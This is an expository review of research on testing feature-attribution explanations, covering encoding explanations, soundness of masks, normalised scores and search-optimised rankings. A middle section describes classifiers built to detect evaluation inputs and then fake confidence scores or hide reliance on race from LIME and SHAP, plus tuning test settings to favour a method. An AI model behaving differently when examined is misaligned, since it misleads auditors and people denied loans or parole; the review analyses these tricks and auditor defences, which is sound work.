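Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding without reference to any particular trick. Let v be a set of inputs, x_v their values, y the label, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the explainer selects exactly the set v. An explanation is encoding if, for some share of cases greater than zero, y and E_v are statistically dependent given x_v. In those cases,

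P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v)

In other words, the explainer's choice of these inputs gives information about the label beyond what their values give. The label can be the true one, when the aim is to explain the data, or the model's output, when the aim is to explain the model.

The punctuation code fits. If half of all reviews are positive and nearly all contain a full stop, finding one in a review leaves the probability that the review is positive at about 0.5, but knowing that the explainer chose to show the full stop raises that probability to nearly 1.

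Puli and colleagues also work through an example like the troponin case. Three inputs, a, b and c, are independent coin tosses with values 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The explainer shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0.

Suppose the explainer shows a = 1. Among all cases with a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 when c = 1 and 0.5 when c = 0. But the explainer shows a only when c = 1, so the explanation encodes c without showing it, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 when the explainer shows a = 1.

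The next table compares this explanation with three that don't encode, using an ideal evaluator. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better.

| Inputs shown | Encoding? | Evaluator accuracy | Log score | Log score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, plus a or b as c dictates | No | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
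| a or b as c dictates, without c | Yes | 90% | −0.44 | −2.5 |
| always a | No | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | No | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Accuracy can't distinguish the complete explanation from the one that hides c, because an evaluator makes the same prediction whether it gives the label a probability of 0.7 or 0.9. The log score can distinguish them, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible log score is never encoding.

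That guarantee no longer holds if a keep budget rules out the complete explanation. With a budget of one input, no explanation gets a better log score than the one that hides c. This matters for suppression tests because they usually impose a small budget.

The example also shows that an explanation that encodes the answer can pass a removal test. Once the selected input is removed, the other two carry no information about the label, so the explanation gets a perfect score from Remove And Retrain. The explanation omits c, a partner of the selected input, but a deletion test doesn't detect missing partners.

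The last column of the table uses STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose:

STRIPE-X = log score − w × leak

The leak is the average mutual information between the label and E_v given the shown values. It is zero if and only if the explanation doesn't encode. In the example the leak is about 0.10, and Puli and colleagues weight it by w = 20. With two equally common labels, blind guessing gives a log score of −0.69, so a STRIPE-X score below that indicates encoding.

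They tested STRIPE-X on pictures divided into four patches. The two patches on the right each showed a cat or a dog, and the colour on the left determined whether the upper or lower animal gave the label. Without the penalty, an explanation that showed the deciding animal but not the colour got a log score of −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always showing the lower animal. With the penalty, its score fell to −0.87 and it ranked below always showing the lower animal. Jethani and colleagues had designed REAL-X to avoid encoding, but when it had to choose one patch, it produced this encoding explanation on every picture.

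But the leak is hard to estimate. If the two colours are equally common, the leak in this task should be about 0.22, but the estimate calculated from the published scores is only 0.02. The large weight still pushed the explanation's score below −0.69, but a weaker code could have gone undetected. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation, some weight is large enough. The smaller the leak, the larger that weight has to be, and a larger weight also magnifies errors in the estimate.

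STRIPE-X also flagged explanations written by Llama 3, which scored −2.78. Each of 10,000 artificial reviews described a day with one adjective and a film with another, and ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". In over 70% of cases, Llama selected the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Llama was prompted to include every word it had looked at but also to select as few words as possible, so the omission may partly reflect conflicting instructions.

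STRIPE-X tests for concealment, which is narrower than faithfulness. An explanation that always selects the same inputs cannot encode the answer, because its selection carries no information. An explanation that always selects a blob in the middle of the picture therefore leaks nothing about the answer, and it would probably also get a good log score if the object is usually in the centre.

### Does the definition answer Hsia and colleagues?

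Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding partly addresses these attacks. It covers explanation methods that use the whole input to form a prediction and then select whichever part of the input best supports that prediction, which is essentially what the first attack does. The attack selects the word "superb" only when the classifier predicts "positive". Because "superb" also appears in some negative reviews, its selection adds information that the word alone doesn't carry.

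Puli and colleagues' theorem concerns the best possible log score, so it doesn't apply to the version of EVAL-X that Hsia and colleagues attacked, which used accuracy and AUROC. In simulations, Puli and colleagues found that several encoding explanations achieved the best possible result on both measures. Using the log score prevents this, but only if the evaluator estimates the probabilities correctly. In their example, a faulty evaluator predicts one label from one meaningless input and the other label from a second, so an explainer can get a perfect log score by choosing between the two inputs. The second attack searches for faults of this kind.

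Puli and colleagues did not run STRIPE-X on either attack. Doing so would be difficult because estimating the leak requires many examples of the same selection, and explanations that select ten tokens from a long review will almost never select the same positions twice. In the Llama experiment, they used only the five most common selections.

### Could the same method justify a wrong label?

Both attacks would work just as well for a label that the classifier had rejected. If the label is "negative" and the review is positive, the word count selects the review's harshest words. Gupta and colleagues turn this into a test, using two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. An ordinary suppression test checks only completeness.

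They found that masks can justify wrong labels even when the network was never trained on masked images. In one case, a network gave a picture of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". A mask optimised for "bird" had an insertion AUC of about 0.90, and one optimised for "frog" reached 0.71.

Their test asks a method for a separate mask for every label. Write f(a) for the model's probability of label a on the full image, and g(a) for the insertion AUC of the mask made for a, with grey as the replacement. The method is α-complete and β-sound for that label if

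- completeness: g(a) ≥ α × f(a)
- soundness: g(a) ≤ f(a) / β

Both α and β are at most 1, and higher is better. The conditions require g(a) to follow f(a) closely, whereas the usual insertion test rewards the highest possible g for the predicted label. The completeness score is g(a)/f(a) and the soundness score is f(a)/g(a), each capped at 1, with small floors so that labels of negligible probability don't dominate. Gupta and colleagues take the worst label's score for each image and average over images.

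This changes a comparison for one photograph, to which the model assigns a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". Gupta and colleagues' own method includes a smoothness penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels in the mask.

| Smoothness penalty | g for "desk" | g for "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
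| Strong | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The usual insertion test gives the weak penalty a better score, but that version also makes "desktop computer" look more than twice as likely as the model predicts.

The same trade-off appeared on 1,000 Imagenette photographs. With the strong penalty, the method scored 0.84 on both completeness and soundness. Weakening the penalty raised completeness to 0.87 and lowered soundness to 0.65. On CIFAR-10, the version with no penalty scored 0.92 on completeness and 0.17 on soundness. The strongest penalty lowered completeness to 0.77 and raised soundness to 0.57.

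A method can easily raise its soundness score by returning the same mask for every label. The probabilities for one masked image have to sum to 1, so if the mask strongly supports the correct label, it can't strongly support a wrong one. One published method in the comparison does this, and it matched the 0.84 soundness of Gupta and colleagues' method. When Gupta and colleagues reused masks in their own method, soundness rose a lot and completeness didn't fall. They suggest checking completeness separately for labels other than the predicted one, where methods that reuse a mask score badly.

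The blob in the middle of the picture also reuses its mask. It scored 0.64 for completeness and 0.71 for soundness. That beat one published method on both measures, and it beat another on completeness and tied with it on soundness. So the two conditions don't ensure that a mask depends on the model.

Gupta and colleagues' theoretical result has a similar limit. They consider a linear classifier that adds up a contribution from each input and predicts "yes" if the total is positive. Without restrictions, a mask that keeps only negative contributions can justify "no". They prove that if the inputs are shuffled and each mask must keep an unbroken run of a certain length, then with high probability no mask justifies the wrong label. But then practically every allowed mask supports the correct label, so the choice of mask hardly matters.

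A faithful attribution can also fail the soundness condition. The model gave "negative" a probability of 0.10 for the film review from the first section, "slow start, superb ending". A faithful ranking of the evidence for "negative" puts "slow" first and "superb" last. Restoring the words in that order gives "negative" probabilities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.10, an average of 0.68. The soundness score is 0.10/0.68, or about 0.15, even though the ranking correctly identifies which words counted against the film.

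This conflict is unavoidable in a two-class model if the attribution for one class is the attribution for the other with the signs reversed. With the same replacement, the insertion AUC for the rejected class is then 1 minus the deletion AUC for the predicted class. When the model is confident, a deletion curve that falls quickly therefore produces a poor soundness score, even though it normally indicates a good attribution. Low soundness is good evidence that a convincing mask proves little about the model's answer, but it doesn't by itself show that the attribution is unfaithful.

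## Can the model or the test settings be arranged to raise the score?

In the cases so far, the explanation was at fault because it kept too much of the input, ignored the model or carried a code. But the score on a removal test also depends on the model and on the choice of replacement, step size and keep budget. Anyone who controls the model or those settings can raise the score without changing the explanation.

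### A model that recognises the test

A film review with 90% of its words missing looks nothing like an ordinary review, so a program can usually detect a removal test. Hsia and colleagues used this to inflate sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. They put a text classifier inside a wrapper that handles each incoming text as follows.

1. A detector decides whether the text is an original, the explanation alone, or an original with the explanation removed. If it isn't an original, the detector also guesses which label the classifier gave to the full text.
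2. If the text is an original, the wrapper passes it to the classifier and returns the classifier's answer.
3. If the text is an explanation alone, the wrapper returns a probability of 1 for the guessed label.
4. If the explanation is missing, the wrapper returns a probability of 0 for the guessed label.

The detector is a BERT model fine-tuned on all three versions of each training text, with the top 10% of words as the explanation. Each combination of classifier and attribution method needs its own detector.

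In an illustration by Hsia and colleagues, a classifier gives a probability of 0.7 to a short positive review, 0.8 to the highlighted words alone, and 0.4 to the remaining words. The wrapper leaves the first value at 0.7 but changes the other two to 1 and 0. Hsia and colleagues flip the sign of sufficiency, defining it as K(m) − f(x), so higher is better. With the wrapper, sufficiency rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and comprehensiveness, f(x) − D(m), rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

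No model could score higher on this review. Comprehensiveness can't exceed f(x) and sufficiency can't exceed 1 − f(x), so a confident classifier can score high on comprehensiveness but not on sufficiency. Adding the two scores cancels f(x) and leaves K(m) − D(m), which can't exceed 1.

The table shows scores without and with the wrapper on two of the benchmark datasets that DeYoung and colleagues assembled.

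| Dataset and attribution | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (sign flipped) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | −0.01 → 0.16 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
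| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.26 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| BoolQ, random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

Sufficiency barely moved on film reviews because it was already close to its ceiling. The classifier's average confidence was 85.8% on the explanations alone, so the wrapper could add at most about 14 percentage points. With the explanations removed, confidence was still 77.7%, which the wrapper could reduce to nearly zero. On BoolQ the classifier's confidence was lower to begin with, so sufficiency had more room to rise.

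Hsia and colleagues were most alarmed by the random explanations. They report a sum of 0.77 for random words with the wrapper on film reviews, compared with 0.37 for LIME without it. However, their results list the same figures for random words on film reviews and on BoolQ, and the film-review figures can't be right. They include a sufficiency of 0.12, but the other rows imply that the classifier's confidence on full film reviews averaged about 0.99, which limits sufficiency to about 0.01. The 0.77 probably belongs to BoolQ alone, where unwrapped LIME scores only 0.16. The conclusion still holds, since wrapped random explanations also scored higher on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, with 0.47 compared with 0.11 for the best unwrapped attribution.

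The detector doesn't have to be very accurate to raise the score. For attention on MultiRC it was right only 82.6% of the time, and comprehensiveness still rose from 0.28 to 0.68. For LIME on BoolQ it was right 99.8% of the time, which is how the sum reached its ceiling.

Predictions on the original texts hardly changed, because the detector classified 99% of them correctly. Hsia and colleagues infer that the explanations hardly changed either. This is convincing for attention weights, which come from a single run on the original text, but less so for LIME, which queries the model on many altered copies of the text. If the detector misclassifies some of those copies as test inputs, LIME's explanation of the wrapped model could differ from its explanation of the original model.

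### Who could use such a wrapper?

Only someone who supplies the model can use the wrapper. This could be a team that enters its own model and explanations in a benchmark, or a company that lets an auditor query its classifier but not inspect it. A researcher who tests a new attribution method on a standard public classifier can't use it. DeYoung and colleagues made their test sets public and invited comparisons between models, though they preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" and didn't single out any metric as the main target.

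An auditor who can read the code would probably notice a detector that sits in front of the classifier. For an auditor who can't, the best clue may be the confidence values, since few ordinary classifiers return almost exactly 0 or 1 for every fragment of text. An auditor could also vary the keep budget without warning, because Hsia and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on explanations of one size.

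Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may fail if the altered texts look natural. Replacements written by a language model, like those of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, might therefore defeat it. Training the classifier on masked texts would not defeat it, because the gaps would still be detectable even if the classifier handled them well.

Before this experiment, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) had already used a model that behaves differently under examination, but to change explanations instead of scores. Both methods query the model on altered inputs. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that uses a sensitive attribute, such as race, on real cases but switches to a harmless rule when it detects an altered input. The explanations then reflect the harmless rule. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. Research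 on defences continues, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

Slack and colleagues' classifier produces a false explanation, so a person refused a loan or parole would receive the wrong reason. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper does not change the quality of the explanation, but it falsifies the evidence about that quality. Hsia and colleagues warn that someone could do both by pairing an explanation method that hides a model's biases with a wrapper that gives the method excellent scores.

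A removal test might not expose Slack and colleagues' classifier even without Hsia and colleagues' wrapper. Suppose the false explanation names the harmless attribute, and the tester suppresses everything else, including race. If the classifier detects that the record has been altered, it applies its harmless rule, which needs only the harmless attribute. If that rule gives the same output for the original record as the rule normally used on real records, the output doesn't change and the false explanation passes. The test offers little protection here because it relies on the same kind of altered input as the methods it is meant to check.

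### Picking the settings

Someone who can't change the model may still be able to choose the test settings. Blücher and colleagues pointed out that a researcher could pick, from their 40 versions of the removal test, one in which a favoured method won. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, developed a procedure to search for such settings.

They first collected settings that published papers commonly use, so that none would look suspicious to a reviewer. These covered three choices:

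- the number of pixels removed per step (14, 28 or 56 for small images, and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet photographs)
- the replacement (noise from a normal distribution, noise from a uniform distribution, or blur)
- whether to normalise the attribution scores beforehand

This gives 18 combinations per dataset. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied them to three attribution methods, LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, chest X-rays and ImageNet. They used the deletion AUC as the score, so lower is better, and did not vary the removal order. A suppression test involves the same choices, and often a keep budget, so the tester has at least as much freedom.

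Changing only what replaces the suppressed features can change which explanation method ranks first. On handwritten digits, with uniform noise as the replacement, saliency came first with 20.23, ahead of KernelSHAP (23.94) and LRP (25.19). With blur, LRP came first with 19.31, ahead of saliency (22.96) and KernelSHAP (24.87).

One version of the search is for the setting that gives a single method its best score. Across the four datasets, this lowered scores by 66% to 82% from a conventional starting point. On chest X-rays, saliency went from 23.28 to 4.23. These figures overstate how much the evidence changed, because the scores run far above 1 and so appear to be areas measured in steps. Removing twice as many pixels per step would halve such an area even if the curve stayed the same. An author could exploit this only by comparing a new score with an old one that used smaller steps, which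 a careful reader would catch.

The other version, which is the more realistic threat, compares methods under the same setting. It looks for the setting that most improves one method's score relative to the total score of the competing methods. The table shows which method came first.

| Dataset | Conventional setting | Search favours LRP | Search favours saliency | Search favours KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
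| Handwritten digits | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| Clothing | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| Chest X-rays | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

In eight of the twelve searches, the favoured method was not already in the lead, and the search moved it into the lead in three of those eight. Two of those wins, both on chest X-rays, were by less than half a point on scores of about 20. On ImageNet the search never changed the winner, but it reduced KernelSHAP's deficit from 3.8 points to 0.45, small enough that someone might call the methods equally good.

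Someone determined to cheat could probably do better, because the search rewards a large total for the rival methods rather than first place for the favoured one. It can therefore select a setting that inflates every score. On clothing, the searches meant to favour KernelSHAP and saliency arrived at identical scores, with saliency ahead. The search also covered only a few settings, three methods and one removal order. An author writing a real paper has many more options, including the choice of dataset.

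As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The tester ranks the methods under every setting on the list and averages the ranks, so the outcome doesn't depend on a single setting. Ranks start at 0 for the best method and are divided by the number of methods. Averaged over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. Saliency had the worst average rank on every dataset, although it had won on three of the four under the conventional setting. A researcher who used that setting in good faith would have reported a winner that most of the other settings didn't support.

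Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that average ranks have drawbacks. Running every setting takes a lot of computation, the result depends on which rival methods are included, and someone still has to choose which settings to list. Instead of picking a single setting that suits a favoured method, an author can raise the method's average rank by adding several similar ones to the list. Bad settings also count towards the average. If half of the replacements mostly measure the model's reaction to strange images, a method can get a good average rank by doing well on those. Publishing the result for each setting alongside the average would let readers discount the ones they distrust.

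### Comparing scores across models

Scores can also mislead without manipulation, because the range of attainable scores depends on the model. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) used words that people had marked as evidence in six text datasets as fixed explanations, and changed only the classifier. On five of the six datasets, these words were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, than for logistic regression or a random forest. A team that compared explanations across classifiers by sufficiency alone could wrongly conclude that the explanations had become worse.

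One cause of high scores is the model's default answer. Carton and colleagues describe a classifier for personal attacks that predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so an explanation with no words is almost perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment. Their correction rescales sufficiency so that an empty explanation scores 0 and the full text scores 1, as Zhao and Aletras later did for soft masking. They divide comprehensiveness by f(x) − f(b), where f(b) is the score for the empty text. The correction needs only one extra run of the model per text.

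It doesn't solve the whole problem, because models can have different score ranges even if they give the same output for the full input and the same output for the empty one, as *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the model's score over all the steps of a removal test. It measures comprehensiveness when the highest-ranked parts of the input are removed first, and sufficiency when the lowest-ranked parts are removed first. Sufficiency in this version is a suppression test averaged over every keep budget.

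The next table shows four of their toy models. Each has four inputs, all equal to 1, and scores 1 on the full input and 0 when all inputs are missing. The limits are the lowest and highest AOPC any ranking can get.

| Model | Lowest AOPC (best sufficiency) | Highest AOPC (best comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 (a or b) + 0.3 (c or d) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
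| 0.7 (a and b) + 0.3 (c and d) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are additive, so the correct attribution is known and reaches both limits. It still scores worse on the first model, only because that model spreads its reliance over more inputs. The last two rows are more troubling, because the worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65 on comprehensiveness, higher than the best possible ranking for the "or" model. On sufficiency, the worst ranking for the "or" model beats the best one for the "and" model. Carton and colleagues' correction changes none of these numbers, because f(x) − f(b) is 1 for all four models.

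Edin and colleagues found similar differences in trained language models. They searched every possible removal order for 339 Yelp reviews with a median length of five words. The upper limit on comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compare such scores across models, some of which claim that a way of training makes models easier to explain.

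Their remedy rescales each score by the limits for the same model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The result runs from 0 to 1. If the lower limit were 0, a score of 0.25 would become 0.83 for the RoBERTa model and 0.31 for the BERT model. The correct attribution now gets a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 for both additive toy models.

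Finding the limits is hard because a text of 12 words has about 479 million removal orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough on most of their datasets, and the search then took about a minute for a text of 100 words and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens on one graphics processor. On AG News, a set of short news items, the search had to keep 1,000 partial orders before the limits stopped changing. Edin and colleagues suspect that a narrow search misses some words there because those words matter only in combination.

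Edin and colleagues found, using Kendall's rank correlation, that normalising changed the rankings of models much more than those of attribution methods. For sufficiency, the correlation between the original and normalised rankings of models was 0.43 on one film-review dataset and 0.47 on longer Yelp reviews. For rankings of attribution methods within a model, it was at least 0.83 on all five datasets. This is to be expected because rescaling can't change which of two methods scores higher on a single text, so the order of methods can shift only when the tester averages over texts with different limits.

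A researcher who compares attribution methods on one model can therefore usually skip the extra computation, although Edin and colleagues caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. Comparing the faithfulness of different models' explanations does require the computation, even if the models differ only in the random seed used for training.

Differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that current attribution methods don't capture. But the upper limit used in normalisation comes from the order that maximises the score, and a correct attribution may not reach that limit when inputs interact, as the Shapley example from Hama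 and colleagues showed for insertion. Some of the gap between the models could therefore come from the choice of upper limit.

Normalisation does not protect against a wrapper either. If a model returns 0 whenever a particular method's top words are missing, removing those words first lowers its output nearly as much as any removal order could. The normalised comprehensiveness would then be close to 1, and the inflated score would look even more like proof of a faithful explanation.

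## Is an explanation built to maximise the score gamed or good?

The search that Edin and colleagues used to find the highest attainable score also produces a word ranking that achieves that score. Someone could present this ranking as the explanation. If the score defines faithfulness, no explanation can be more faithful. But if the score is only a proxy for faithfulness, the search may have found the ranking that benefits most from the proxy's errors.

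As shown earlier, the sufficiency loss, f(x) − K(m), combines the effect of the missing information with the model's response to the replacement. Most attribution methods don't account for that response, so it lowers the loss for some of their selections and raises it for others. A search for the smallest loss can find inputs that really support the output, or inputs that produce a confident answer only when everything around them is blank.

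### Searching for the best score

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) argue that anyone who trusts comprehensiveness and sufficiency should search for the ranking that scores best on them, instead of inventing a method and hoping it scores well. They say an explanation solves a metric for a given input if no other explanation scores higher. Some ordinary methods already produce such explanations. For example, one method scores each word by how far the output falls when that word alone is removed, so it always gets a perfect 1 on a metric that correlates word scores with those falls.

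Zhou and Shah maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every possible number of words. This difference equals the average of K(m) − D(m), which is the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC. Each term depends only on which words are in the top m, so a partial ranking can be scored before the rest is filled in. They can therefore use a beam search like that of Edin and colleagues, keeping the best 100 partial rankings at each step.

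They tested the search on a RoBERTa classifier and film-review sentences with an average of 19 words.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

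The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, search for sets of words instead of a ranking. They look for a separate set for each metric and each limit on how many words are kept, so the words that best preserve an answer can differ from the words whose removal best destroys it. Their Parallel Local Search starts from ten random sets of the required size. From each one, it repeatedly tries a similar set it hasn't tried before and adopts it only if the score improves. Every method in their comparison had a limit of about 1,000 model runs per explanation.

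The next table shows some of the results, in percentage points. Random search tries random sets and keeps the one with the best score. The masked-text rows are for classifiers that were also trained on texts with most words masked.

| Dataset and metric | Training | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs), sufficiency (lower is better) | Ordinary | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
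| SNLI, sufficiency | With masked text | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Ordinary | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| BoolQ, comprehensiveness | With masked text | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. But random search, which tries many random explanations and keeps the one that scores best, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. This casts some doubt on the metric, because repeated guessing usually scored better than a leading attribution method.

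*Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (Wang and Wang, 2024) optimises the removal order directly for images. It divides each photograph into 49 square patches and searches for the best order by simulated annealing. This method repeatedly swaps two patches in the order, and early on it sometimes accepts a worse order to avoid getting stuck. The main objective is again the gap between the curves for lowest-first and highest-first removal. On six ImageNet classifiers with three kinds of replacement, the optimised order scored between 1.7 and 2.7 times as high as the best of eight published attribution methods.

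To check how close annealing came to the true optimum, they divided images into only 16 patches, found the best set of patches of every size, and used those results as an upper limit for any ranking. The annealed order almost reached that limit. Published methods therefore fall far short of the best possible score, which could mean that they produce poor explanations or that a high score requires something other than a good explanation.

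### Does the search exploit the test?

Zhou and Shah looked for signs of exploitation in their rankings and found little. On average, removing words in beam search's order changed the classifier's decision after 25.2% of the words were gone, compared with 28.1% for LIME's order. They also added random noise to the rankings, because a ranking that relied on flukes in a few word combinations should score much worse when the order changes slightly. Beam search's scores fell a little faster than the others but remained the best on the metrics it had targeted.

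These checks still delete words from sentences, so a ranking that exploits the classifier's reaction to broken sentences could pass them too. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They randomised the labels of the reviews and inserted a sentence that matched the new label, so a classifier could do well only by using the inserted text. When only one class had inserted text, beam search placed 92% of the inserted words at the top, compared with 84% for LIME. When both classes had it, the figures were 67% for beam search and 72% for LIME. Beam search was therefore about as good as LIME at finding the inserted words, despite its much clearer lead on the metric.

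Hase and colleagues' results suggest that part of such a lead comes from unnatural inputs. On SNLI, Parallel Local Search found words that left the ordinary classifier more confident than the full text did. With the classifier trained on masked text, even the best words it found lowered confidence by 14 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that the metrics are easier to optimise on out-of-distribution inputs, because it is easier to find words that push confidence to 0 or 1. The two classifiers may also rely on different words, so the gap doesn't measure exploitation exactly. The search still beat LIME by 13 points on the masked-text classifier, for which unnatural inputs are much less of a problem.

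Wang and Wang found clearer gaming when they optimised the order of patches for deletion alone. That order did extremely badly when they removed the lowest-ranked patches first. Confidence dropped quickly, even though these patches were supposedly unimportant. Like Srinivas and Fleuret, they attribute this to the damage that removal does to the image. The heatmaps also became noisier as the patches became smaller. An order optimised for lowest-first removal did well in both tests, so they recommend lowest-first removal over highest-first.

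That recommendation probably depends on patch size. Each of their 49 patches is 32 pixels wide, large enough to contain a recognisable part of an object. When researchers optimised lowest-first removal over single words or pixels, the results looked like nonsense.

### Confident answers from meaningless fragments

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a suppression test continues for as long as the model's answer stays the same. Their method, input reduction, removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats until any further removal would change the answer. They use a beam search of width five to look for the shortest result.

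Given a passage about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Such results were typical, with reduced texts averaging 2.3 words for reading-comprehension questions, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for questions about images. Input reduction removed words only from the question, or from one sentence of the SNLI pair, and left the passage, image or other sentence intact.

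People's reading comprehension score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on the shortened texts, and their accuracy on questions about images fell from 76% to 41%. When Feng and colleagues showed people the shortened text next to randomly chosen words from the original, they had little preference for either in most of the tasks.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, turned a similar procedure into a definition of explanation. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of inputs that keeps the model's score for its decision above a chosen threshold when all other inputs are missing. Their method finds one by removing inputs step by step. This is effectively a suppression test in which the tester fixes the pass mark and searches for a small set of inputs that meets it.

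In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the method to image classifiers. They kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to the average colour. A network trained on ordinary images classified 92.5% of the full images correctly and the same share of these fragments. It was slightly more confident on the fragments. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. Four people who classified 100 of the fragments were right only 19% of the time.

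On ImageNet, the classifier needed an average of 9% of the pixels to keep its confidence at 90% or more. Many of these pixels lay near the edges of the photographs. For a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table instead of the pizza, and for a traffic light, they lay in the sky.

### Wrong explanation or flawed model?

An attribution that highlights "did" or a patch of sky would get an almost perfect sufficiency score. Feng et al. and Carter et al. both trace such results to flaws in the model. Feng et al. describe a question about where the Broncos, a football team, practised. The first word removed was "Broncos", which made the question unanswerable but hardly changed the model's confidence. They argue that a low score for "Broncos" is therefore correct, because the model failed to use a word it needed. Carter et al. argue that if a model relies only on patterns that look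 like nonsense to people, a faithful explanation has to show those patterns. A tidier explanation would mislead people about how the model works.

The argument depends on that "if". The model does give its answer when it receives only the fragment, but the fragment may not have produced the answer on the full input. The model could use the whole object in an ordinary photograph and also give a confident answer from 51 isolated pixels that play almost no part in its normal decisions.

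A simple control is to give the reading-comprehension model the passage without any question. If it picks the same answer, "did" explains nothing, because almost any word would have led to that answer. The random fragments are a similar control for CIFAR-10. They reduced accuracy to 10%, so the choice of pixels clearly mattered.

Testers can also give the fragment to other models. Feng and colleagues fed 150 reduced SNLI texts to a model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This suggests that both models had learned the same shortcuts from the data, which would fit earlier findings that models can often do this task with only one of the two sentences. Carter and colleagues, by contrast, found that one CIFAR-10 network classified fragments with 94.8% accuracy, while a second network with the same architecture and training data but different random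 starting values classified the same fragments with only 25.8% accuracy.

Carter and colleagues interpret the poor transfer as evidence that different networks rely on different patterns. But we would also expect poor transfer if the search had found quirks in one network's reaction to nearly blank pictures. Transfer alone can't settle the question, because a faithful explanation of one network need not be true of another.

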